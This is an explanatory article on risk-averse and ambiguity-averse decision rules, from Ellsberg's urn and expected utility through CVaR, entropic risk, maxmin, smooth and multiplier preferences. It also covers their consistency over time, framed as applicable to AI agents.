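# Risk-averse and ambiguity-averse decision rules for AI agents, and their consistency over time

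## Risk, ambiguity and consistency over time

Risk-averse and ambiguity-averse decision rules are formal methods for choosing cautiously under uncertainty. An agent using a risk-averse rule accepts a lower average payoff to reduce its exposure to bad luck when the odds are known. An agent using an ambiguity-averse rule gives something up to depend less on odds it does not know. Economists and control engineers developed most of these rules for investors, insurers and machines. The rules also apply to AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions towards a goal, and to developers deciding whether to release them.

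Many of the rules are inconsistent over time. When an agent makes a sequence of choices, these rules rank one plan highest at the start and a different one highest halfway through, even though the agent foresaw everything that could happen in between.

Risk is uncertainty about which outcome will occur when the probabilities are known, as with the roll of a fair die. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, or about which model of the world is right.

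### The three-colour urn

The standard demonstration that people treat risk and ambiguity differently comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Ellsberg asked readers to imagine an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random, and the reader considers four bets on its colour. The last column of the table below gives the chance of winning each bet, following Machina and Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013).

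| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer I to II, and IV to III. Each preference looks sensible by itself, since I and IV have a known chance of winning, while the chances for II and III could be much better or much worse. But no single prior (the probability distribution an agent holds before seeing evidence) is consistent with both preferences. If p(R), p(B) and p(Y) are the probabilities of the three colours, and the utility of $100 is 1 and of nothing is 0, then a bet's expected utility is its probability of winning. Preferring I to II requires p(R) > p(B). Preferring IV to III requires p(B) + p(Y) > p(R) + p(Y), which simplifies to p(B) > p(R), a contradiction. Risk aversion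 can't explain these preferences, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs, so any utility function that ranks $100 above nothing gives the same two inequalities.

Dropping p(Y) from both sides applies the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with the payoff on yellow raised from $0 to $100, so anyone who obeys the principle and prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV.

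Ellsberg's evidence came from questioning people, several of them prominent economists, rather than from a controlled experiment. Their answers differed. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, but Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg last questioned him, and wished to stand by his choices. According to Machina and Siniscalchi, experimenters have since confirmed the usual pattern of ambiguity aversion. Its strength is open to doubt, however. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the points at which subjects became indifferent between the risky and the ambiguous bets, and found ambiguity aversion to be only a secondary phenomenon.

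According to Ellsberg, the bets differ in the quality of the information behind the likelihoods, meaning its amount, its reliability, and how far different sources agree. Someone facing the urn knows that a third of the balls are red. This excludes most distributions and leaves those that assign 1/3 to red, x to black, and 2/3 − x to yellow, for any x between 0 and 2/3. These distributions form a set of priors, none of which the agent can dismiss. Drawing a few balls would narrow the set but still leave many candidates.

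### Chance inside a model and doubt about the model

Outside the laboratory, ambiguity usually comes from not knowing which model is right, rather than from an unknown proportion. Ilut and Schneider (2022), in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, use the example of whether the sea will rise by more than a foot by 2050, an event to which climate models assign different probabilities. Suppose one model gives a probability of 1/6 and another gives 1/2. An agent with a single prior who trusts them equally uses the average, 1/3. If new research then brings both models to exactly 1/3, flood insurance is worth the same to this agent as before, because the agent had already treated its doubt about which model was right as ordinary risk and included it in the average.

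An ambiguity-averse agent reacts to the same news. While the models disagree, it keeps both figures in its set of priors, and if it would lose from flooding, it values insurance as though the rise were relatively likely. Once the models agree, the set shrinks to one prior and the agent becomes less cautious. Whether this reaction is wise is disputed, but an agent that uses a single prior throughout cannot react this way.

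In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent use "ambiguity" more narrowly, for not knowing what weight to give each model on a list. They use "misspecification" for the possibility that a model on the list gives flawed probabilities in ways nobody has identified. Both count as ambiguity in the broader usage above. Misspecification is harder to handle, because reweighting the models cannot fix a list on which every model is wrong.

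### Plans and a two-branch example

Under the standard decision rule, expected utility maximisation, an agent assigns a utility u(x) to every payoff x and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, E[u(X)]. If u(x) = x, the agent maximises expected value. If u rises more and more slowly as x grows, the agent is risk-averse. The certainty equivalent (CE) of a gamble is the guaranteed amount the agent values exactly as much as the gamble, so u(CE) = E[u(X)]. For an even chance of 0 or 10, an expected-value maximiser has a certainty equivalent of 5. An agent with u(x) = √x gets an expected utility of about 1.58 from the same gamble, so its certainty equivalent is 2.5.

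A model of choice over time must also describe how one step leads to the next, usually as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every state the agent might reach, including states that may never come up.

A small example shows what can go wrong. A fair coin is tossed. On tails, the agent receives 20 and has no choice to make. On heads, it chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. The agent therefore has two possible policies, taking the 4 on heads or gambling on heads.

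Risk aversion does not by itself make an agent inconsistent over time. Before the toss, an expected-value maximiser computes ½ · 20 + ½ · 4 = 12 for the sure 4 and ½ · 20 + ½ · 5 = 12.5 for the gamble, so it plans to gamble. After heads, it compares 4 with 5 and still prefers to gamble. The agent with square-root utility prefers the sure 4 at both points. Before the toss, its expected utility is about 3.24 with the sure 4 and 3.03 with the gamble, and after heads it is 2 with the sure 4 and about 1.58 with the gamble.

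Both agents are time-consistent (economists say "dynamically consistent"), which means that a plan they judge best at the start is still the one they judge best at every later point. Both also satisfy consequentialism, which has a narrower meaning here than in ethics. A consequentialist agent judges a choice only by what can still happen. Once it has seen heads, for example, it makes the same choice whether the payoff on tails was 20, 0 or 1,000. An agent could have either property without the other. For example, an agent that kept to its plan after heads because of the payoff on tails would be time-consistent but not consequentialist.

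### Why expected utility stays consistent

The agreement between the two moments is no accident of the numbers. Let Z be whatever the agent learns between the start and the later choice, and let P(z) be the probability that it learns z. For any policy π, with payoff X(π), the law of iterated expectations gives

E[u(X(π))] = Σ P(z) · E[u(X(π)) | z], summing over all z.

Suppose that π is best at the start, and yet that after some observation z\* of positive probability the agent prefers to continue in another way. Let π′ be the policy that copies π everywhere except after z\*, where it switches to the preferred continuation. The switch comes after the observation, so it leaves P(z\*) alone. On every other branch the two policies coincide and their terms cancel:

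E[u(X(π′))] − E[u(X(π))] = P(z\*) · (E[u(X(π′)) | z\*] − E[u(X(π)) | z\*]).

Both factors on the right are positive, so π′ was already better than π at the start, which contradicts the assumption that π was best. In the coin example, the gap between the plans is 0.5 before the toss and 1 after heads, and the ratio of the first gap to the second is the probability of heads. With several rounds of information, the same argument applies at each round.

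Doubt about the model changes nothing so long as the agent has one prior over models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Give model θ the weight w(θ), and let P(z | θ) be the probability of observing z under it. Bayes' rule sets the new weight at w(θ | z) = w(θ)P(z | θ)/P(z), where P(z) is the average of P(z | θ) under the old weights. It follows that

Σ w(θ) Σ P(z | θ) E[u | z, θ] = Σ P(z) Σ w(θ | z) E[u | z, θ],

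with the outer sum over models on the left and over observations on the right. Hansen and Sargent make this exchange with integrals in place of sums, and conclude that the decision rule which is best on average before the data arrive is also best under the updated weights afterwards. They attach one condition: the options open to the agent after one observation must not depend on what it would have done after another. A single cap on the total probability of harm, which the agent may divide among the branches as it likes, would break that condition.

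The proof works because expected utility is a probability-weighted sum, so any branch that two plans share cancels out. This cancellation is the sure-thing principle again. Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that consequentialism and time consistency are together equivalent to that principle combined with Savage's rule for updating preferences. Anyone who makes the usual choices at the urn violates the principle, and so must give up consequentialism or time consistency in some decision problem, for instance when news about the ball's colour arrives midway. Inconsistency can also arise when the odds are known. Conditional value at risk, the average payoff over the worst share of cases, is not a sum over branches, and it can favour the gamble before the toss and the sure 4 after heads.

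When people have to give up either consequentialism or time consistency, they more often give up time consistency. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) found that subjects acted in line with consequentialism more often than with time consistency. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues found that most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both properties, while most ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied consequentialism. These results describe human subjects and don't settle which property a designer should want in a machine.

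### What inconsistency costs an agent

If an agent prefers the gamble before the toss but the sure 4 after heads, the mildest consequence is that it drops its plan and wastes anything it spent preparing for the gamble. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes a familiar human counterpart, a worker who always intends to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence as each opportunity to save comes near. The worker may end up saving nothing without ever having chosen that outcome.

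Other parties can also make money from the reversal. Suppose the agent starts with a contract that pays 20 on tails and 4 on heads. Before the toss, a trader offers to replace the 4 with the gamble for a fee of 0.1. The agent accepts if its preference is strong enough to be worth the fee. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers to change the gamble back into the 4 for another 0.1, and the agent accepts again. It ends with 3.8 on heads and 19.9 on tails, instead of the 4 and 20 it would have had without trading. This is related to the money pump, which philosophers use to argue against cyclic preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man with $100 trades his computer three times, at a dollar a trade, and ends with the type he began with and $97.

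An agent that foresees its own reversal will refuse the trader's first offer, but it also knows that it will not carry out the plan it now likes best. It may therefore pay to have the sure 4 removed as an option, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Carrying out the original plan against later preferences is called precommitment. Some philosophers, including Edward McClennen, hold that a rational agent can do this by resolve alone. An agent that can neither bind itself in advance nor rely on resolve may even turn down free information, since learning more would trigger the reversal.

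Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein take this kind of behaviour as a reason to regard the usual choices at the urn as a mistake. Siniscalchi disagrees. He points out that information never has negative value to an agent that can commit itself, so refusing information shows only that the agent values commitment more. In his view, an agent that still endorses its preferences after reflection need not regard them as mistaken. This seems right as a defence against the charge of irrationality, but it is less helpful to someone building an agent, who has to supply the means of commitment or accept the loss.

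The remaining difficulty is computing the plan. Dynamic programming finds a best policy by solving the last step first and working backwards. For each state it records the value of the best action there, V(s) = max over a of E[r + V(s′)], where r is the reward and s′ the next state, and the calculations for earlier steps use only that value. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2^100 possible policies, more than 10^30, but dynamic programming evaluates only 200 combinations of state, action and step.

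The shortcut of working backwards relies on time consistency, which Machina and Siniscalchi call essential for the resulting plan to be optimal at the start. For the agent that reverses its preference, working backwards selects the sure 4 after heads and discards the gamble, even though the agent ranks the gamble first before the toss. A search over whole policies would find the gamble, but the agent will not go through with it after heads.

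## Risk measures and ambiguity-averse preferences for a single decision

An agent that chooses only once has no later preferences that could conflict with its plan, so it can depart from expected utility without becoming inconsistent over time. There are many alternatives to expected utility. Mathematicians working on finance developed risk measures for known odds, and economic theorists developed ambiguity-averse preferences for unknown odds. The two families are closely related.

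A single gamble illustrates how most of these rules differ. A fair coin pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, so the expected value is $50.

### Value at risk, CVaR and the entropic risk measure

A risk measure turns an uncertain payoff X into one number. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, treat that number as the capital a bank must add to a position before a supervisor will accept it, so a lower number is better. The formulas below reverse the sign to give the payoff's value to the agent, so higher is better.

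Value at risk (VaR) at level q is the largest amount c for which the chance of receiving less than c is no more than q:

VaR_q(X) = max{c : P(X < c) ≤ q}.

Banks use low levels such as 1% or 5%. For the coin gamble, VaR is $0 at any level below one half and $100 at any higher level. Because VaR is a single point of the distribution, it may not reflect very large losses. For example, if an investment gains $10 with probability 0.96 and loses $1,000 with probability 0.04, its VaR at the 5% level is $10, and it would still be $10 if the loss were $1 million.

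Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level q is the average payoff over the worst share q of cases. With q = 0.8, the worst 80% of cases for the coin gamble consist of all the tails (50%) and some of the heads (30%), so its CVaR is (0.5 · 0 + 0.3 · 100)/0.8 = $37.50. For the investment at the 5% level, CVaR is about −$798 with the loss of $1,000 and about −$800,000 with the loss of $1 million. At q = 1, CVaR equals the expected value, and as q approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible payoff. Some writers call the same quantity expected shortfall or average value at risk. An equivalent formula is easier to use in computation:

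CVaR_q(X) = max over z of {z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/q}.

For the coin gamble the best z is 100, and the formula gives 100 − 50/0.8 = 37.5 again.

The entropic risk measure is the certainty equivalent of an agent with exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−αx):

Ent_α(X) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)].

The parameter α sets the degree of risk aversion. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the coin gamble is worth −100 · ln(½ + ½e^(−1)), or about $38.0. As α falls towards 0, the measure approaches the expected value, and as α grows, it approaches the worst payoff. For modest gambles, the measure is close to the mean minus α/2 times the variance, which here is 50 − 0.005 · 2,500 = $37.50.

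### The coherence axioms

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". For a value V, where higher is better, the properties are as follows.

- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every case, then V(X) ≥ V(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount m to the payoff adds m to its value, so V(X + m) = V(X) + m.
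- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all payoffs by some λ ≥ 0 multiplies the value by λ.
- Superadditivity: V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y), so holding two positions together is never worse than holding them apart. With the sign reversed, this is the better-known property of subadditivity.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
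| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no |

VaR is not superadditive because it ignores losses whose total probability is below the chosen level. Suppose two independent projects each have a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise break even. At the 5% level, each has a VaR of $0, so a manager who looks at them separately sees no risk. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the VaR of the pair is −$100. CVaR does not have this problem. It is −$80 for each project and −$103.20 for the pair, which is better than the separate values' sum of −$160. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2016 rules for market risk, partly for this reason.

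Critics of superadditivity point out that when two insurers merge, a coherent measure may let them hold less capital than they held separately, which may increase the losses that the capital fails to cover. A merger also means that a failure in one business can bring down the other. The axiom is sensible for a portfolio whose parts do not affect one another, but when joining two activities creates new ways to fail, the combined payoff is not the sum of the separate payoffs.

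The entropic measure fails positive homogeneity, arguably with good reason. Doubling the stakes of the coin gamble to $200 raises its entropic value from $38.0 to only $56.6, whereas its CVaR doubles to $75. The doubled gamble is the original added to itself, so the entropic measure also fails superadditivity. Föllmer and Weber regard homogeneity as questionable because it makes an acceptable position acceptable at any size. Consider an even chance of winning $120 or losing $50. Its CVaR at q = 0.8 is $13.75, so an agent using CVaR accepts it, and would also accept an even chance of winning $120 million or losing $50 million. An entropic agent with α = 0.01 values the original bet at about $2.50 and accepts it, but refuses the bet at double stakes, which it values at about −$34.

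Mathematicians therefore often replace homogeneity and superadditivity with the weaker requirement that a mixture of a share λ of X and a share 1 − λ of Y has a value of at least λV(X) + (1 − λ)V(Y). Measures that satisfy this, together with monotonicity and translation invariance, are called convex risk measures, although V itself is concave because higher values are better here. CVaR and the entropic measure both qualify, but VaR does not.

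Translation invariance excludes most expected-utility agents. The agent with square-root utility from the previous section values the coin gamble at $25. If it also receives a sure $100, it values the total at about $145.70 instead of $125, because it becomes less risk-averse as it grows richer. According to Föllmer and Weber, a result of Bruno de Finetti implies that the entropic measure, with expected value included as its limit at α = 0, is the only translation-invariant measure that is also the certainty equivalent of an expected-utility maximiser. Economists call translation invariance in such an agent constant absolute risk aversion (CARA).

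Coherence also doesn't guarantee that an agent who values two lotteries equally will put the same value on a fair coin toss between them. An expected-utility maximiser always does, but an agent that uses CVaR may not. At q = 0.5, a sure $0 has a CVaR of 0, and so does a lottery that loses $10 with probability ¼ and wins $10 with probability ¾. A fair toss between them loses $10 with probability ⅛, pays nothing with probability ½ and wins $10 otherwise. Its worst half contains all of the losses and none of the wins, so its CVaR is −$2.50. The agent could therefore accept either lottery but refuse the toss, which suggests that problems can arise when a choice has several stages.

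### A set of priors: maxmin expected utility

Risk measures like these need a probability for every payoff. Ellsberg's urn does not supply one, since the chance x of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for an agent that works with a whole set C of priors. The agent computes the expected utility of an option under every prior in C and ranks options by the lowest result:

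V(X) = min over P in C of E_P[u(X)].

Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. Bet I (on red) has an expected utility of 1/3 under every prior, and bet IV (on black or yellow) has 2/3. The expected utility of bet II (on black) falls to 0 under the prior with no black balls, and that of bet III (on red or yellow) falls to 1/3 under the prior with no yellow balls. The agent therefore prefers I to II and IV to III, as most people do. These preferences don't contradict each other because the agent evaluates bet II with the prior that has no black balls and bet III with the prior that has no yellow balls.

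Certainty-independence is one of the two most important axioms. It concerns mixing, where a lottery with fixed odds gives the agent either its chosen option or some other prize. If the agent prefers f to g, it must still prefer f after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a prize that does not depend on the unknown state. Expected utility requires the agent to keep its preference after mixing with anything, including a bet on the urn.

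The axiom of uncertainty aversion requires an agent that is indifferent between f and g to like any mixture of them at least as much as either. A maxmin agent that allows for every composition of the urn values a bet on either black or yellow at 0. If a fair coin decides which colour it bets on, its chance of winning is ½x + ½(2/3 − x) = 1/3 for every x. The coin turns ambiguity into risk, so the agent values the mixture at 1/3.

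Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies these axioms, along with the more routine axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, exactly when its choices fit the maxmin formula for some closed and convex set of priors. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its choices determine that set uniquely.

The set C is hard to interpret, though. Suppose one agent admits any x from 0 to 2/3 and values bet II at 0, while another admits only x between 1/6 and 1/2 and values it at 1/6. The second agent may have better information about the urn, or it may have the same information and mind ambiguity less. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, object that maxmin cannot separate these two explanations. If C must contain exactly the priors that the information leaves open, then every agent looks only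 at the worst case, and two agents with the same information can never differ in caution.

### Weighting the priors: the smooth rule

Their alternative keeps beliefs and attitudes apart. The agent gives each candidate prior a weight, written μ, computes expected utility under each, and passes the result through an increasing function φ before averaging:

V(X) = E_μ[φ(E_P[u(X)])].

The weights represent the agent's beliefs about the priors, the curvature of u its attitude to risk, and the curvature of φ its attitude to ambiguity. If φ is linear, the two averages reduce to one and the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes expected utility that varies across priors. For example, it may assign a 20% chance to a particular expert being the best informed, yet treat that chance more cautiously than a 20% chance in a lottery.

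Suppose the agent considers three compositions of the urn, with 0, 30 or 60 black balls, and gives each a weight of 1/3. Let φ(y) = −exp(−ay), which Klibanoff and colleagues call constant ambiguity aversion. For each bet, the table shows the known chance of winning that the agent would find equally good.

| Bet | Straight-line φ | a = 3 | a = 30 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
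| II (black) | 33.3% | 23.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| III (red or yellow) | 66.7% | 56.4% | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| IV (black or yellow) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Every positive a produces the usual choices, and the values approach those of maxmin as a grows. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the extreme case of their model, in which ambiguity aversion is infinite.

The two rules also differ in how they treat small stakes. With linear utility, a maxmin agent that admits every composition would pay nothing for a ticket worth $100 if the ball is black, and would not sell it for less than $66.67. The gap between its buying and selling prices is still two-thirds of the prize when the prize is one cent. A smooth agent with exponential φ would buy or sell a one-cent ticket at very nearly a third of a cent, because φ is almost linear over so short a range. This gives the smooth rule a considerable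 practical advantage for an agent that makes thousands of minor choices.

A drawback of the smooth ambiguity model is that the agent needs weights μ over the priors. One of the model's axioms makes the agent an expected-utility maximiser for bets on which prior is correct, but someone who cannot say how many balls in an urn are black may be no better able to say how likely each composition is. In 2010 the economist Larry Epstein criticised the model using Ellsberg-style thought experiments. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply in *Econometrica*, argues that the model handles his examples naturally and that they even show some of its strengths compared with maxmin. The practical difficulty of choosing the weights remains. If they are arbitrary, a concave φ reduces the effect of getting them wrong but does not remove it.

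### Charging for implausible priors: variational and multiplier preferences

Maxmin either admits a prior or excludes it. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini relaxed this in 2006 with variational preferences, under which every prior Q carries a charge c(Q) ≥ 0:

V(X) = min over Q of {E_Q[u(X)] + c(Q)}.

The agent treats a prior Q as fully credible if its penalty is zero and excludes Q if its penalty is infinite. If the penalty is in between, Q affects how the agent evaluates an option only if the option does badly enough under Q to outweigh the penalty. Maxmin is the special case in which every penalty is zero or infinite.

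Variational preferences replace one axiom, certainty-independence, with a weaker condition, as Föllmer and Weber explain. When two bets are each mixed with the same constant prize in the same proportion, their ranking must stay the same if the prize changes, but it may change if the proportion does. Mixing with a constant reduces the stakes, so a variational agent may rank the same bets differently at large stakes than at small ones.

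Multiplier preferences, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics from robust control theory, set the penalty on a distribution Q to θ times its relative entropy with respect to a baseline distribution P. Relative entropy is H(Q|P) = E_Q[ln(dQ/dP)], where the density dQ/dP is the factor by which Q makes a case more or less likely than P does. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q moves probability towards cases that P makes unlikely. A large θ penalises departures from the baseline heavily, so the agent acts almost like an expected-utility maximiser, while a small θ makes it very cautious.

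In their chapter on ambiguity, Hansen and Sargent apply the charge to the weights on models. The minimisation then has an explicit solution. The cautious weight on a model is its baseline weight multiplied by exp(−U/θ), where U is the option's expected utility under that model, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. This tilts belief towards the models that are bad for the option. Substituting it back gives

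V = −θ ln E_P[exp(−U/θ)],

which ranks options exactly as the smooth rule does with φ(y) = −exp(−y/θ).

We can check this with the urn. With θ = 1/3, which corresponds to a = 3, the agent evaluating bet II shifts its weights on the compositions with 0, 30 and 60 black balls from one third each to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights give black a 14.16% chance. The entropy term adds 8.87 percentage points, and the sum, 23.03%, matches the table. For bet III the weights are reversed, with 0.67 on the composition without yellow balls.

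### How the two families are related

An agent may doubt the probabilities inside its model as well as the weights on several models. Apply the entropy charge directly to the probabilities of the payoffs, with u(x) = x and θ = 1/α, and the result is the entropic risk measure:

−(1/α) ln E_P[exp(−αX)] = min over Q of {E_Q[X] + (1/α)H(Q|P)}.

The coin gamble with α = 0.01 shows why. Let s be the chance of heads under Q. The expression to minimise is

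100s + 100[s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2(1 − s))].

Lowering s below one half reduces the expected payoff but raises the charge. The two effects balance where ln(s/(1 − s)) = −1, which gives s = 0.269. Under this pessimistic coin, the expected payoff is $26.9 and the charge is $11.1. Their sum is $38.0, the same value that exponential utility gave.

CVaR limits changes to the probabilities instead of penalizing them. It equals the lowest expected payoff over all distributions Q whose density relative to P is at most 1/q, so no outcome can be more than 1/q times as likely under Q as under P. With q = 0.8, the limit is 1.25, so the probability of tails can rise from 0.5 to 0.625. The probability of heads then falls to 0.375, and the expected payoff is $37.50.

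These are two instances of a general result called dual representation. Under mild continuity conditions, as Föllmer and Weber set out, every coherent risk measure is the lowest expected payoff over some set of distributions, and every convex one is the lowest value of expected payoff plus a penalty. Coherent measures thus correspond to maxmin with u(x) = x, and convex measures to variational preferences. Positive homogeneity in risk measures, like full certainty-independence in preferences, keeps the agent's degree of pessimism from depending on the size of the stakes. A multiplier agent with the entropic rule becomes more pessimistic as the stakes grow. It treats the coin as if the chance of heads were 0.269 at stakes of $100 and 0.119 at $200.

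The urn example shows that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are different. CVaR and the entropic measure are law-invariant, which means they depend only on the probabilities of the payoffs and not on the events that produce them. An agent using either one needs a single baseline distribution for the urn. If it strictly prefers bet I to bet II, it must think black less likely than red. Bet III then has a better chance of winning than bet IV, so the agent cannot also strictly prefer IV to III. With a baseline of 1/3 for each colour and q = 0.8, CVaR values bets I and II at $16.67 each, and bets III and IV at $58.33 each. The set of distributions over which CVaR takes the worst case includes some in which red has a chance of only 1/6, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

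A maxmin agent with linear utility, by contrast, values the coin gamble at its full $50, since the coin is fair under every prior in its set. It is cautious only about bets on the colours whose proportions are unknown. Both rules take the lowest expected value over a set of distributions, but the sets differ. A designer who wants both kinds of caution can combine them, for example by computing CVaR under each prior and taking the lowest result. In the urn example, this gives $16.67 for bet I and $0 for bet II.

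Multiplier preferences also cannot produce the usual choices if the agent applies the penalty to one baseline distribution over colours, because the rule is then law-invariant. They can produce those choices if the agent applies the penalty only to the weights on the urn's possible compositions, as in the check above.

### Rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility

Another way to be cautious when the odds are known is to transform the probabilities themselves. The economist John Quiggin proposed this in 1982, in what economists now call rank-dependent utility. The agent sorts the payoffs from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. It then counts the worst payoff in full and adds each improvement over it, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

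V(X) = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summing over i from 2 to n.

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r is strictly convex, for instance r(p) = p², the agent gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability. With u(x) = x and r(p) = p², the coin gamble is worth 0.25 · 100 = $25, which is also the expected value of the lower payoff from two independent plays.

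CVaR belongs to this family, with linear utility and r(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/q). For the coin gamble, r(0.5) = 0.375. Föllmer and Weber also report that any law-invariant coherent risk measure is the lowest value over some collection of weighted averages of CVaR at different levels.

Quiggin meant his theory to describe how people behave. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the same formula, under the name risk-weighted expected utility, as an account of what rationality permits. In her view, u measures how much each outcome matters to the agent, and r measures how the agent trades off the worse possibilities in a gamble against the better ones. Expected utility can represent risk aversion only through the curvature of u, so an agent that values each extra dollar equally must accept every favourable bet, even one it can take only once. Buchak considers it reasonable for such an agent to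 refuse a bet of this kind.

The standard evidence that people's preferences violate expected utility comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Set u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = v. Under expected utility, the first preference requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1v, so v < 1.1, while the second requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v > 1.1. With r(p) = p² and v = 2, both preferences hold. The sure million has value 1 and the gamble has value r(0.99) + r(0.1) = 0.9901. The 10% chance of $5 million has value 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million has value 0.0121.

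These choices violate the sure-thing principle, as Ellsberg's do, but the odds here are known rather than unknown. Buchak's critics think rationality requires following this principle. A single choice cannot be inconsistent over time, so in that case their objection has to rest on the principle alone.

Rank-dependent utility is law-invariant, so it does not explain the usual choices at the urn. David Schmeidler developed a counterpart for unknown odds, which replaces r(P(A)) with a number v(A) for each event A. These numbers need not add up as probabilities do. At the urn, v could be 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow together, which are the lowest probabilities these events could have. As Gilboa and Schmeidler note, this rule coincides with maxmin when v satisfies a convexity condition, as it does here.

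### Choosing the inputs

The designer must specify something different for each rule. In the table, utilities are linear and the agent trusts the coin unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Inputs | Value of the coin gamble |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | one prior, level q | $0 (q < 0.5) or $100 |
| CVaR | one prior, level q | $37.50 (q = 0.8) |
| Entropic | one prior, α | $38.0 (α = 0.01) |
| Rank-dependent | one prior, u, r | $25 (r(p) = p²) |
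| Maxmin | a set of priors, u | $50 |
| Smooth | priors with weights, u, φ | $50 |
| Multiplier | a baseline, u, θ | $50, or $38.0 if the charge applies to the coin itself (θ = 100) |

CVaR and the entropic measure give nearly the same value here, but they differ widely on rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000 has an expected value of −$0.002. CVaR with q = 0.05 multiplies the weight of a loss by at most 20, and values this risk at −$0.04. The entropic measure with α = 0.01 has no such limit and values it at about −$619. An agent using CVaR may therefore do too little to avoid a very unlikely catastrophe, while an entropic agent will pay enormous sums to avoid one.

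The entropic agent is also cautious about gains. When α = 0.01, an even chance of a prize or nothing is worth less than $69.32 to it, however large the prize, because the gamble's value only approaches −100 · ln(½) as the prize grows. CVaR at q = 0.05 ignores the best 95% of cases, so it gives the same value to an option that usually pays $1 and one that usually pays $1 million if their worst 5% of cases are alike.

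One practical way to set α is to find a bet that the designer regards as only just acceptable and solve for the α that gives it a value of zero. For an even chance of winning $120 or losing $50, that α is about 0.011 if amounts are in dollars, or 0.00011 if they are in cents. Föllmer and Weber describe a related index by Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano, which measures the riskiness of a bet by the reciprocal of this break-even α, here about $91.

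A designer who uses CVaR may not need to choose q. If option X has at least as high a CVaR as option Y at every q, then every expected-utility maximiser whose utility is increasing and concave likes X at least as much as Y. This condition is called second-order stochastic dominance. If the two options' CVaR curves cross, the choice depends on q, and the preferred option changes at the values of q where they cross.

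Limited data also make CVaR hard to estimate. In 1,000 test runs, CVaR at the 1% level is the average of the ten worst results. If a serious failure happens once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that the tests will contain no example of it, and the estimated CVaR will then understate the risk. VaR is less sensitive to errors about extreme outcomes, but only because it ignores those outcomes. Föllmer and Weber conclude that no law-invariant measure has every desirable property. Britain's Turner Review of the 2007–2009 banking crisis raised a broader problem, that banks had relied too heavily on one probability model fitted to past data. Regulators responded by adding a "stressed" VaR, which uses figures from periods of financial stress and so in effect adds a second prior.

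Designers of ambiguity-averse agents can get a set of priors from several sources. Klibanoff and colleagues mention experts who report different probabilities, and a statistical model whose parameters the agent knows only to within a 95% confidence interval. Hansen and Sargent also consider the set of all priors within a fixed relative entropy of a baseline. Their axioms do not determine the size of that set or the weight of the penalty, just as the axioms of expected utility do not determine how risk-averse an agent should be.

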